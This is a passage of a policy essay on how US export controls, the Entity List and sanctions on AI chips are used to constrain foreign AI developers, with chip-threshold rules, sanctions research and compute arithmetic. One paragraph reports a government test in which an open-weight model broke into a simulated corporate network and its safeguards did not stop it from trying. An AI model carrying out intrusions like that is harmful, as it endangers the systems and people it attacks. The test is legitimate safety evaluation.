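# Trade Sanctions and Export Controls as Tools for Constraining AI Developers Abroad

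## What a state can reach when the AI developer is abroad

Trade sanctions and export controls are legal limits on what people under a state's authority may sell, ship, buy or finance across its borders. Governments have long used them against weapons programmes and hostile states. Since 2022 the United States has also used them to limit which foreign companies can build advanced artificial intelligence, mainly by controlling the chips that AI models run on. A government can't license, inspect or fine an AI company in another country as it can one on its own territory, but it may have power over something that company needs.

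A deal in Jakarta shows how these powers divide. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, which retells a Wall Street Journal investigation, follows the hardware from California. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the design of AI chips, sold chips of its Blackwell generation to Aivres, a Californian server builder. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 chips each, for about $100 million, to Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company. Aivres had already found Indosat a customer for them, a Shanghai start-up called INF Tech that develops AI for finance and health. By October 2025 the racks stood in Jakarta, and a Shanghai company had the use, over a network, of 2,304 chips that US rules kept out of Shanghai. Lawyers told the Journal that this was legal. (A repeat of the sale would need a US licence under a rule of November 2026.)

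Three governments had power over the arrangement, each over a different party. The United States could forbid Nvidia and Aivres to sell, and could attach conditions to the chips that still applied once they were in Indonesia. It could not send inspectors into Indosat's building on its own authority, or tell INF Tech what to train and how to test it. Indonesia could inspect the building or close it. Only China could give INF Tech orders directly. This worries American critics of such deals, because China can compel a company to work with the state later, whatever the company is doing now.

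Indonesia is a host country here, meaning a third country whose data centres hold controlled chips, often for foreign customers. Washington can ask a host to use its powers but cannot use them itself. In March 2025 the US asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country, the Malaysian trade minister told the Financial Times (reported in Fortune, 2025). That July, Malaysia began requiring permits for powerful US chips. By November 2026 it was considering a law to monitor data centres and the chips they use (AsiaOne, *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use*, 2026). Malaysia's cooperation has limits, however. A week later a new trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that operators should follow the US rules, but that Malaysia "cannot simply accuse" when nobody had yet given it evidence of tenants re-exporting chips (AsiaOne, *Malaysia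 says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

Private companies can go further than a US decision legally requires. In late November 2026 Washington added the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed and six related firms to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that may not receive controlled items without a licence. Megaspeed has denied evading US controls. A listing restricts shipments but does not order anyone to evict a tenant in Malaysia. Yet *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reported that Malaysia's investment agency would advise every operator in the country not to host, lease space to or serve the seven firms. Within days DayOne Data Centers cut ties with Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (Malaysiakini, 2026). Lenders may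 react in the same way. A property consultant in Johor, Malaysia's main data-centre region, said that projects depending heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get financing (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

Here, an "unregulated jurisdiction" is a place where the acting state's AI rules do not apply and the local authorities impose no equivalent ones. The term is relative to the acting state. Places like Shanghai are often called unregulated, but China has AI laws, and since 2023 it has required providers of many public chatbots to register their algorithms and pass a security assessment. Neither the United States nor the European Union can enforce those laws or make China adopt others. A laboratory in San Francisco is just as far out of China's reach.

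### Why chips are the usual point of control

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the technical inputs to AI into data, algorithms and compute. Compute is the computing power used to train and run a model, mostly supplied by specialised chips in data centres. Anyone who has the data, algorithms or finished model can copy and send them as files, but chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. Large clusters of chips also draw enough electricity to be hard to hide, and officials can count chips and measure their speed.

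The amount of compute a developer needs depends on whether it is training a model or running one. During training, a program processes an enormous body of text or other data and gradually adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that encode what the model has learned. Running the finished model computes an answer without changing the parameters. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data, and running the model takes about two per parameter for each token it reads or produces.

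Take an illustrative model with one trillion parameters, all of them active at every step, and 15 trillion tokens of training data. Training requires

6 × (1 × 10¹²) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 9 × 10²⁵ operations.

If each chip sustains 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, which is roughly right for a Blackwell chip, 10,000 chips finish the training run in about 104 days. INF Tech's 2,304 chips would need around fifteen months. ByteDance, the Chinese parent of TikTok, planned to use about 36,000 chips in Malaysia through a company called Aolani Cloud, according to The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia*. Those chips could finish the run in a month. But the finished model, stored at one byte per parameter, occupies a terabyte of memory, which six Blackwell chips can hold.

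One server can run a copy of a model that took thousands of chips to train. Serving millions of people takes many copies, and therefore thousands of chips. A chip control therefore most constrains developers that want to train a leading model or sell one to a mass market. It does little to stop someone from downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has published its trained parameters, and running it on a single machine. Sastry and colleagues add that some narrow systems with dangerous capabilities need little compute even to train. They also acknowledge that their focus on deep learning, an especially compute-hungry branch of AI, biases their analysis towards the importance of chips.

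Chips are also an attractive target for controls because so few companies can make them. The designer sends its plans to a fabrication plant, or foundry, which prints the circuits on silicon. The most advanced plants use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project circuit patterns with light of very short wavelength. High-bandwidth memory, made of stacked memory chips, sits next to the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it busy.

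| Step | Leading suppliers | Governments with direct authority over them |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, AMD, Google | United States |
| Fabrication of the most advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
| EUV lithography machines | ASML, the only supplier | Netherlands |

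The US government has direct authority over only part of this chain. For the rest, it must rely on allied governments to adopt matching controls or use a foreign direct product rule, which applies US export law to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. China has its own chip designers and foundries, and the leverage the chain gives depends largely on how far they can replace foreign suppliers.

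### Three families of tools

A state can constrain a developer abroad by withholding inputs. US chip controls are the main example, but a state can also restrict chipmaking machines, rented computing power and access to other companies' models. This works before the developer has built anything, but only while the developer can't get an adequate substitute from another supplier.

A state can also impose a market access ban, which keeps a foreign developer's products or services from customers in that state. The European Union has little control over AI chips beyond the lithography machines, but it has hundreds of millions of customers most developers would like to reach. A ban costs the developer revenue and protects people at home, but the developer can still train the same model and sell it elsewhere.

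A state can also forbid dealings with named parties. The Entity List does this for controlled goods, and financial sanctions go further by freezing a target's assets. These measures suit a state that objects to a particular company, but they are a poor fit for a whole class of activity because a new company with a new name is not on the list.

A state can use more than one of these tools against the same company at once. ByteDance is not allowed to import Blackwell chips into China. In January 2026 it also gave up control of TikTok's US operations, after Washington had threatened for years to shut the app out of the American market. In every case the state gives the order to someone within its reach, such as an exporter, an app store or a bank, who then refuses to deal with the foreign developer.

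### Exports, re-exports and licences

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, sets US export controls on chips. It writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Its main authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it regulate exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

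The Jakarta racks can illustrate all of them. Aivres made an export when it shipped them from California. If Indosat sent them on to Singapore, that would be a re-export. Indosat would need US permission if the rules required it for that destination, even though Indosat is not American and the racks would not pass through the United States. If Indosat sold them to another company in Jakarta, that would be an in-country transfer. INF Tech's engineers did none of these things when they logged in from Shanghai, since no chip moved. An Nvidia spokesman, commenting on ByteDance's Malaysian deal, said that the rules by design "allow clouds to be built and operated outside controlled countries". The government has since taken a different view. In a rule of November 2026, BIS imposed a new control on such data centres and made assertions about the legality of earlier deals. *BIS Issues Interim Final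 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert by the law firm Morrison Foerster, calls those assertions "contestable".

A licence requirement means that nobody may ship or transfer the item without government permission. How often the government grants permission depends on its licence review policy, which it sets separately. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse unless the applicant gives them a reason to approve. Under "case-by-case" review, they consider each application with no presumption either way.

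The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved some exports to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. It applied to Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell, and its equivalents. The agency expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. The change covered only shipments from the United States to users in China and Macau. Re-exports to China from third countries stayed under a presumption of denial, and so did exports to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere. Although the policy was meant to keep computing power from China, the revision gave a Chinese company a better chance of a licence for an H200 in Shanghai than in Jakarta.

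Export controls and financial sanctions work differently in law, though news reports often call both "sanctions". An export control applies to an item even after it changes hands, while a financial sanction covers nearly everything a named person or company does. Under the chip rules, INF Tech can keep a dollar bank account and buy any American product that is not on the control list. If the US Treasury, which runs financial sanctions, froze its assets, American banks would have to block its money and Americans could not sell it even ordinary goods such as office chairs. The Entity List has features of both, since it names a party but restricts only items that US export law covers.

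### US chip rules from October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022.** BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China, citing military uses and human rights abuses.
- **October 2023.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the 2022 rule. From 17 November exporters also needed a licence to supply companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, wherever the company's offices were.
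- **2 October 2024.** BIS began to offer foreign data centres advance approval, so that exporters could supply them without a separate licence for each shipment. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country had to give security assurances.
- **December 2024.** The Bureau of Industry and Security tightened its controls again, chiefly to reach high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking equipment from outside the United States.
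- **15 January 2025.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips and a control on the parameters of some closed models.
- **May 2025.** The Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- **30 September 2025.** BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026, according to the Federal Register (2025).
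- **15 January 2026.** BIS eased its review of H200 exports to China, on the ground that American leadership in AI brings security benefits.
- **31 May 2026.** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the November 2023 requirement for Chinese-headquartered companies still applied abroad.
- **19 November 2026.** A new rule took effect for data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also required licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying US-headquartered users, and formally withdrew most of the AI Diffusion Rule. The stated purpose, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), was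 to stop companies from getting round the existing controls through data centres in third countries. "Super intelligence" is the term that US official texts now use for AI.

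## Setting the aim and checking whether there is leverage

A government with power over a chip supplier or a bank still has to decide what it wants from the developer abroad. It may want to prevent the developer from ever training a model above a certain capability, or only to delay it. It may want the developer to change its conduct, for example by letting outside evaluators test its models before release. Or it may want to punish one company as a warning to others. Officials often cite several of these aims for the same measure, but a measure that serves one aim can defeat another.

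Denial succeeds if the developer lacks the capability for as long as it is dangerous. It doesn't require the developer's agreement, but the control may have to last for decades. A government that settles for delay accepts that the developer will eventually gain the capability. Delay succeeds only if officials use the time, perhaps to fix software that a stronger model could attack or to negotiate limits.

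To change a foreign developer's conduct, a government needs both a threat and a promise. If Washington wanted INF Tech, a Shanghai company with access to 2,304 Blackwell chips in Jakarta, to accept safety tests, it would have to threaten to cut off the chips and promise not to if the company agreed. Under a policy of denial, INF Tech would lose the chips either way, so it would gain nothing by agreeing. A threat also gives the target time to stockpile before the cut-off. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, warns that governments expecting a global ban on advanced AI development may stockpile chips before it starts. A government that wants denial therefore does better to act without notice.

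A punishment works if it changes how other companies behave. After Washington put the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed on the Entity List in November 2026, a data-centre operator dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary within days. If officials wanted to frighten off Megaspeed's partners, the listing worked, whatever Megaspeed did next. If they also want to reform Megaspeed, they have to offer it a way off the list, but making that easy weakens the warning to other companies.

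### What research on sanctions has found

Most research on sanctions asks whether they change a foreign government's conduct. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) collected 174 cases from 1914 to 2000, and counted some more than once because they had more than one goal or phase. It gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the sanctioning government got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied them. A product of 9 or more counted as a success, which can mean that the goal was only partly achieved and that sanctions made a modest contribution. By this generous standard, about a third succeeded.

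| Goal of the sanctions | Successes | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest change of policy | 22 | 43 | 51% |
| Change of regime, or democratisation | 25 | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 4 | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening military potential | 9 | 29 | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 10 | 33 | 30% |
| All | 70 | 204 | 34% |

The target mattered as well as the goal. Sanctions succeeded in 46 percent of cases where the two countries had been on cordial terms, and in 19 percent where they had been antagonists. Most of the successes against antagonists also involved military force or the threat of it. Sanctions succeeded in 28 percent of cases against autocracies and 47 percent against democracies. In the last 15 years of the twentieth century, the median sanctioning economy was 453 times the size of its target, whereas the American economy is less than twice the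 size of China's. An American demand on Beijing therefore has poor odds of success, though the odds are better for a demand on a small, friendly host country such as Malaysia.

Robert Pape, a political scientist, thought even the one-third figure far too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work* (1997), he re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' book had claimed among 115 cases. He credited sanctions only where the target had made a significant concession and nothing else explained it better. Force had settled 18 of the 40 cases. In Rhodesia, for example, sanctions had done little to the economy in ten years, and Pape attributed the end of white rule to guerrilla war. In eight other cases the target had conceded nothing of substance, six were trade disputes or otherwise not sanctions, and three were impossible to judge. That left five successes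 in 115 cases, or just under 5 percent. Hufbauer and colleagues still reported 34 percent in their 2007 edition.

Pape's figure covers only attempts to coerce, though it is often quoted as if it applied to economic pressure in general. Pape deliberately excluded the "strategic embargo", which withholds particular goods to prevent or delay an improvement in an adversary's military capability. Chip controls that aim at denial or delay belong in that category, so the figure is not evidence that they fail, though it does give reason to doubt that chip controls can extract concessions.

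Another objection to the low success rates is that the data leave out the most successful threats. A target that believes the threat and would rather concede than suffer sanctions should concede before they begin. Sanctions are therefore imposed disproportionately on targets that have already decided to hold out. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, tested this on 195 American disputes over trade barriers, labour standards and environmental rules, where formal procedures leave a record of threats. The United States got significant concessions in 66.7 percent of the cases that ended at the threat stage and in 41.7 percent of those where it imposed sanctions. In the environmental disputes, the rates were 92 and 53 percent.

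A larger dataset supports the point but shows a smaller difference. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers 1,412 cases, including 567 that never went beyond a threat. If negotiated settlements count as successes, 262 cases succeeded at the threat stage (46 percent of the threat-only cases) and 314 succeeded after imposition (37 percent of the others). The overall success rate ranges from 27 to 56 percent, depending on whether settlements count as successes and whether cases with no known outcome stay in the total.

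A demand that a developer accept safety testing looks more like Drezner's regulatory disputes than like a demand to surrender territory, which is mildly encouraging. But a government that regards AI as the basis of its future military power may see even a testing requirement as a threat to its security. Hufbauer and colleagues expect sanctions to fail when the target has equal leverage and cares more about the outcome. Even when the sanctioning state has more leverage, they consider success against a more determined target possible but unlikely.

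### Dependence and substitution

Chip controls work through one scarce input, so the damage that sanctions do to a whole economy is a poor guide to how well they work. The usual theory of this kind of leverage comes from Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman's *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Global networks such as financial messaging and the internet have hubs through which most traffic passes. A state with authority over a hub can cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) applies the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them.

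Cutting off a developer's access to chips conflicts with gathering information about it. A cloud company can see who rents its chips and sometimes what they do with them, but it can no longer see this once it turns the customer away. Barnett recommends steering small buyers towards rented chips in large data centres because governments can keep track of those chips. An official who wants information about a developer may therefore prefer to let it keep renting.

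Before relying on a chokepoint, an official has to establish that the target depends on the input. The League of Nations' 1935 sanctions on Italy over its invasion of Abyssinia left out oil, the commodity whose loss would have hurt Italy most. A company that trains leading AI models is far more exposed to controls on AI chips than one that runs a downloaded model for a few customers.

A target's dependence on its current suppliers may not last. In 1948 more than half of Yugoslavia's trade was with the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. Stalin cut off that trade, and by 1954 more than 80 percent of Yugoslavia's trade was with the United States and Western Europe. Hufbauer and colleagues estimate that Western aid left Yugoslavia better off than before, by about 2.5 percent of its national product a year. Substitutes also need not be as good as the original. An AI developer that loses access to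 advanced chips can use more of a slower chip, rent chips in another country or find a more efficient way to train.

Targets can replace some inputs much faster than others. American export controls on strong encryption in the 1990s failed because anyone could copy the software, and Washington had largely dismantled them by 2000. Satellite navigation took longer to replace, but the possibility that the United States might deny its GPS signal led Europe, Russia and China to build or revive their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. "Coercion invites exit, and repeated coercion accelerates it," Woodward and Rogoyski write. Advanced chipmaking is harder to reproduce than either, but each time a government cuts off supplies, it gives the target and some third parties a reason to pay for an alternative. Each cutoff therefore reduces the dependence that the government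 may later want to use to change the target's conduct.

Other suppliers can undo the control much sooner. Morgan and colleagues found that, under their stricter definition of success, 51 percent of multilateral sanctions worked, compared with 31 percent of unilateral ones. Hufbauer and colleagues caution that cooperation is seldom decisive and that governments put too much faith in watertight barriers. That is probably right for sanctions on a whole economy, since the target still pays more for the goods that leak through. But a single outside supplier with enough capacity can defeat a chokepoint control by meeting the target's whole need. Officials therefore need to know which foreign companies could supply the target and whether their governments would stop them.

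If the aim is to change conduct, the target must know what it has to do to get the restrictions lifted. The US chip controls of October 2022 set out no steps by which China could achieve this. That is consistent with an aim of denial or delay, but it gives a Chinese laboratory no reason to think that better safety practices would get it more chips.

### How long a shortage of compute lasts

Gains in efficiency gradually weaken a control on compute. As algorithms improve, developers can train a model of a given ability with less computation. Suppose a developer has one tenth of the compute it needs for a particular model, and the requirement falls *g*-fold each year. After *t* years the requirement has fallen by a factor of *gᵗ*. The developer can train the model once that factor reaches ten:

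*gᵗ* = 10, so *t* = ln 10 / ln *g*.

Barnett cites estimates of *g* that range from 3 to 60, a spread wide enough to change the policy.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*g*) | Wait if the developer's compute stays fixed | Wait if its compute doubles each year |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 0.8 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 0.5 years |

The last column allows for chips that a developer may smuggle, rent or buy domestically. If its compute grows *h*-fold a year, the wait is ln 10 / ln(*gh*) years. The column uses *h* = 2. Both columns assume that the developer learns of each efficiency gain immediately. If the leading laboratories keep their best methods secret, the developer's *g* will be lower than theirs and its wait will be longer.

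A developer with too few chips can sometimes finish training a model sooner by waiting for better methods before it starts. If a model needs 10,000 chips for 104 days, a developer with only 1,000 could start immediately and finish in just under three years. At *g* = 3, it could instead wait about a year for methods to improve, train for eleven months, and finish in a little less than two years. If it waited until its 1,000 chips could do the job in 104 days, it would finish about five months later than with the one-year wait.

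Leaders also advance, since a leader with ten times the compute can use the same new methods to train a stronger model. If both sides' compute doubles every year and both get the same efficiency gains, the weaker developer stays behind by a constant lag, shown in the last column of the table. At *g* = 3, it reaches each level of ability 1.3 years after the leader. If the control also makes the weaker developer's stock of chips grow more slowly than the leader's, the lag increases.

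### Whether the window is closing

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries about models that are dangerous whoever builds them. *The Closing Window* starts from a possible international agreement in which major powers would forbid training runs above a certain amount of compute, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centres, restrict research that would help developers get round the limit, and let each other verify compliance. It then examines how governments could lose the ability to carry out such an agreement, even if they all came to want one.

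The spread of hardware is one way to lose leverage. Most AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but smuggling and ordinary sales are putting more chips in places where nobody may be able to account for them. Better algorithms make those chips more useful, until a cluster too small to monitor can train a dangerous model. Limits on compute would be pointless if a single consumer chip were ever enough to train one.

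Released models are the third route and the hardest to close, because a few chips can run a model that took thousands to train. Even if a developer never publishes a dangerous model and agrees to delete it, other states can't reliably verify that every copy is gone. Barnett rates the spread of hardware as difficult to reverse, and efficiency gains and the creation or release of a dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse. Since nobody knows in advance when these changes will become irreversible, Barnett wants governments to act early by tracking chips and keeping chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspection later.

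The opposing view is that the side with more compute stays ahead. Sastry and colleagues point out that the general performance of large language models improves predictably with more compute, although they too list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of compute controls. On this view, cheaper training lets a laggard match the leader's earlier models, but by then the leader is building better ones.

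A test from July 2026 offers some support for each side. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had just released. The model had to break into a simulated corporate network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about twenty hours. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole intrusion once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same performance from those models.

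The leaders were clearly ahead of Kimi K3. But Kimi K3, which anyone could download, had broken all the way through a weakly defended network, and its own safeguards had not stopped it from trying. At one byte per parameter, it would fit on about sixteen Blackwell chips. A control that keeps a rival from assembling ten thousand chips does very little to keep it from getting the sixteen needed to run this model.

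The compute-lead argument is therefore stronger when the danger depends on who has the better AI. If the US government fears that China's armed forces will have better AI than its own, it needs a lasting lead, which efficiency gains don't necessarily remove. Barnett's case is stronger when the fear is that a model could help a small group cause a catastrophe, because someone else having a better model then matters little, except to the extent that defenders can use it first. In that case, the delay formula gives a rough idea of the time available.

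How to use that time depends on the aim. Barnett's agreement would require China's consent to inspection and would also bind American laboratories. Such consent is possible, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive nuclear inspections despite deep distrust. But chip controls could help obtain it only if Washington were willing to relax them in return, which a policy of permanent denial rules out.

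## Writing a chip control that reaches foreign buyers and factories

Officials have to tell exporters which chips need a licence. BIS defines most controlled chips by technical measurements, because a manufacturer could escape a rule that only named products by altering a chip slightly and renaming it. BIS also needs legal grounds to control a chip that is made in Taiwan, bought by a Singapore company and never brought to the United States.

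### How the rules measure a chip

BIS gives each kind of controlled item an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips come under ECCN 3A090, whose main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation.

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, and these operations make up most of a neural network's computation. The formula includes a 2 because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Their published speeds already include this doubling, so in practice TPP is the published speed, in trillions of operations per second, times the bit length.

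The bit length is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process. Nvidia's H100, from the generation before Blackwell, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Its TPP is about 15,800 at either bit length. If a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest one counts. H100 data sheets also list 3,958 trillion operations a second, but the rule excludes that figure because it depends on skipping zeros in the data.

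The speeds below come from the manufacturers' published specifications. AMD designs the MI325X and Nvidia the others.

| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 |
| A100 (80 GB version) | 624 | 4,992 | 2,039 |
| H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 |
| MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 |
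| B200 (Blackwell) | 4,500 | 36,000 | about 8,000 |

A limit on TPP alone would invite manufacturers to sell smaller chips in larger numbers. A quarter of an H100 would have a TPP of 3,958, and a buyer could wire four of them together. Since October 2023 the rule has therefore also used performance density:

performance density = TPP ÷ die area in square millimetres.

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits, and the calculation counts only silicon from modern production processes. An H100 has a die of 814 mm² and a density of 19.4. A quarter of an H100 would have a quarter of the TPP on a quarter of the area, so its density would still be 19.4. A chip comes under 3A090 if it meets any row of this table:

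| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A company making miniature H100s would have to cut each one to about a tenth of the original to avoid the control. Connecting ten times as many chips is expensive and slows computation.

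The two entries separate the most capable chips from a middle group. For the middle group, BIS created an exception called Notified Advanced Computing, which let exporters notify the agency of a planned sale and go ahead if the agency did not object. The rule also exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres if their TPP is below 4,800. This exempts most gaming cards, but Nvidia's RTX 4090 was slightly over the limit. Nvidia then made a slower version for China, the RTX 4090 D.

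### Designing chips to fit under the threshold

Under the original rule of October 2022, a chip needed a licence only if it scored 4,800 or more and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The A100 just met both conditions, with a score of 4,992 and a connection speed of exactly 600. The second condition made some sense because the thousands of chips that share a large training run must constantly exchange intermediate results, so slower connections should slow the training.

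Nvidia responded with the A800, an A100 with its connection speed reduced to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it introduced the H800, an H100 with its connection speed cut from 900 gigabytes a second to 400. The H800's TPP was still more than three times the threshold, but Nvidia could sell it in China without a licence. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

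Officials came to see the connection test as a mistake. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that it had learned some uncontrolled chips offered "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. Its October 2023 rule dropped the connection test and added a limit based on performance density, which brought both the A800 and the H800 under control.

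Nvidia then designed the H20 to fall below the new thresholds. Its die is the same size as the H100's, but it has only 15 percent of the H100's TPP. The H20's TPP of 2,368 is just under the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is under the 3.2 threshold. Nvidia kept the memory fast because 3A090 set no threshold for a processor's memory bandwidth.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a developer runs a finished model. If the model's parameters fill 70 gigabytes of one chip's memory, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes to produce each token of text for a single user. At most, an H20 can do that about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times. The H100 is faster when it serves many users at once, because it reads the parameters once for the whole group and calculation becomes the bottleneck. In training, the H100 can be nearly seven times as fast as the H20.

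In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it now needed a licence to export the H20 to China. BIS can use such letters to impose a requirement on a particular company without publishing a rule. The letter also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. By August the administration was offering to license H20 sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

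The history of the H20 shows the trade-off in writing a threshold. A published number tells exporters what is lawful before they invest, but it also tells designers exactly how much performance they can keep. The government can restrict such a chip overnight by letter, but the company then loses money on a product that was legal when it designed it, and other exporters learn little about what will be legal next year.

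A lower threshold would reduce the gain from designing chips just below it, but many more harmless chips would need licences. Adding more measurements would also make evasion harder, but it would make the rule more complex. One commenter told BIS that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the October 2022 rule, and that many companies would either not know whether they were complying or stop lawful exports to be safe. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) denied that the rule was so obscure, but simplified the calculations in 3A090.

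Which measurement to add depends on what officials fear. If they mainly want to delay the training of new models, a limit on TPP achieves much of that, and they can tolerate sales of the H20. If they worry about China running existing models at scale, they also need a limit on memory bandwidth.

### The terms for selling H200s to China

When BIS moved the H200 to case-by-case review in January 2026, it set a limit on memory bandwidth. To qualify, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 is well below both limits. The MI325X is only 81 points under the TPP limit, and the B200 exceeds both limits.

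A limit so close to an existing chip's performance would normally encourage companies to design a new chip just under it, as Nvidia did with the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security prevented that by confining the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule. Applicants must also explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. This approach works at least until the chips it covers become obsolete.

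A chip within the limits is only considered for a licence, and the exporter must also certify that it meets several conditions. One condition is that the combined TPP of a given product shipped to China and Macau may not exceed half the combined TPP of the same product shipped to customers for use in the United States, counted from its American launch. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could seek licences for up to 500,000. In TPP, that equals about 220,000 B200s, or 22 times the 10,000-chip Blackwell cluster that could train a trillion-parameter model in 104 days. The cap preserves an American lead in H200s, but Chinese developers could still do a great deal of training with them.

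The exporter must also show that the sales will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from chips meant for American users. Before each shipment, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States must test a sample there to confirm the chips' declared performance.

The remaining conditions concern the Chinese buyer, which must screen its customers and keep out military users, including remote ones. If it rents out the chips, it needs BIS's approval to share the parameters of models trained on them with anyone not named in the application. The exporter must list intended remote users from China and seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

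These licence conditions are hard to verify once the chips are in China, where US officials have no right to inspect data centres. BIS can check the paperwork and refuse the next licence, so buyers have reason to comply only while they expect to want more American chips. A licence also doesn't guarantee a sale, because the Chinese government can discourage companies there from buying.

On 14 January 2026, alongside the new policy, President Trump imposed a 25 percent duty on imports of a narrow group of chips that includes the H200, with exemptions for uses such as American data centres. H200s are usually made in Taiwan and must enter the United States for testing before they can go to China, so the importer pays the duty. Shipping directly from Taiwan would avoid it, but those shipments still face a presumption of denial. Trump had said in December 2025 that the government would take 25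 percent of H200 sales to China. It probably collects the money at import because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

Congress may replace some of the administration's discretion over chip licences with a fixed ban. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the draft defence bills that both chambers released on 8 December 2026, would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences to export the most powerful AI chips to companies in China, according to Stan (2026), in *Jetten says Europe must decide ‘our own economic future’ on MATCH Act*. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expected the Act to keep Blackwell chips from China for at least 18 months.

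### Applying US law to a chip made in Taiwan

The EAR cover everything physically in the United States and every item of US origin, wherever it is now. A chip that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates in Taiwan is neither. If TSMC ships it straight to a buyer in Shanghai, the United States needs another reason to require a licence. It gets one from the foreign direct product rule, which works in roughly this order:

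1. **Production.** Officials ask whether someone made the chip directly with certain US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment is itself the product of such technology. Leading foundries use American machines and design software, so the answer for an advanced chip is almost always yes.
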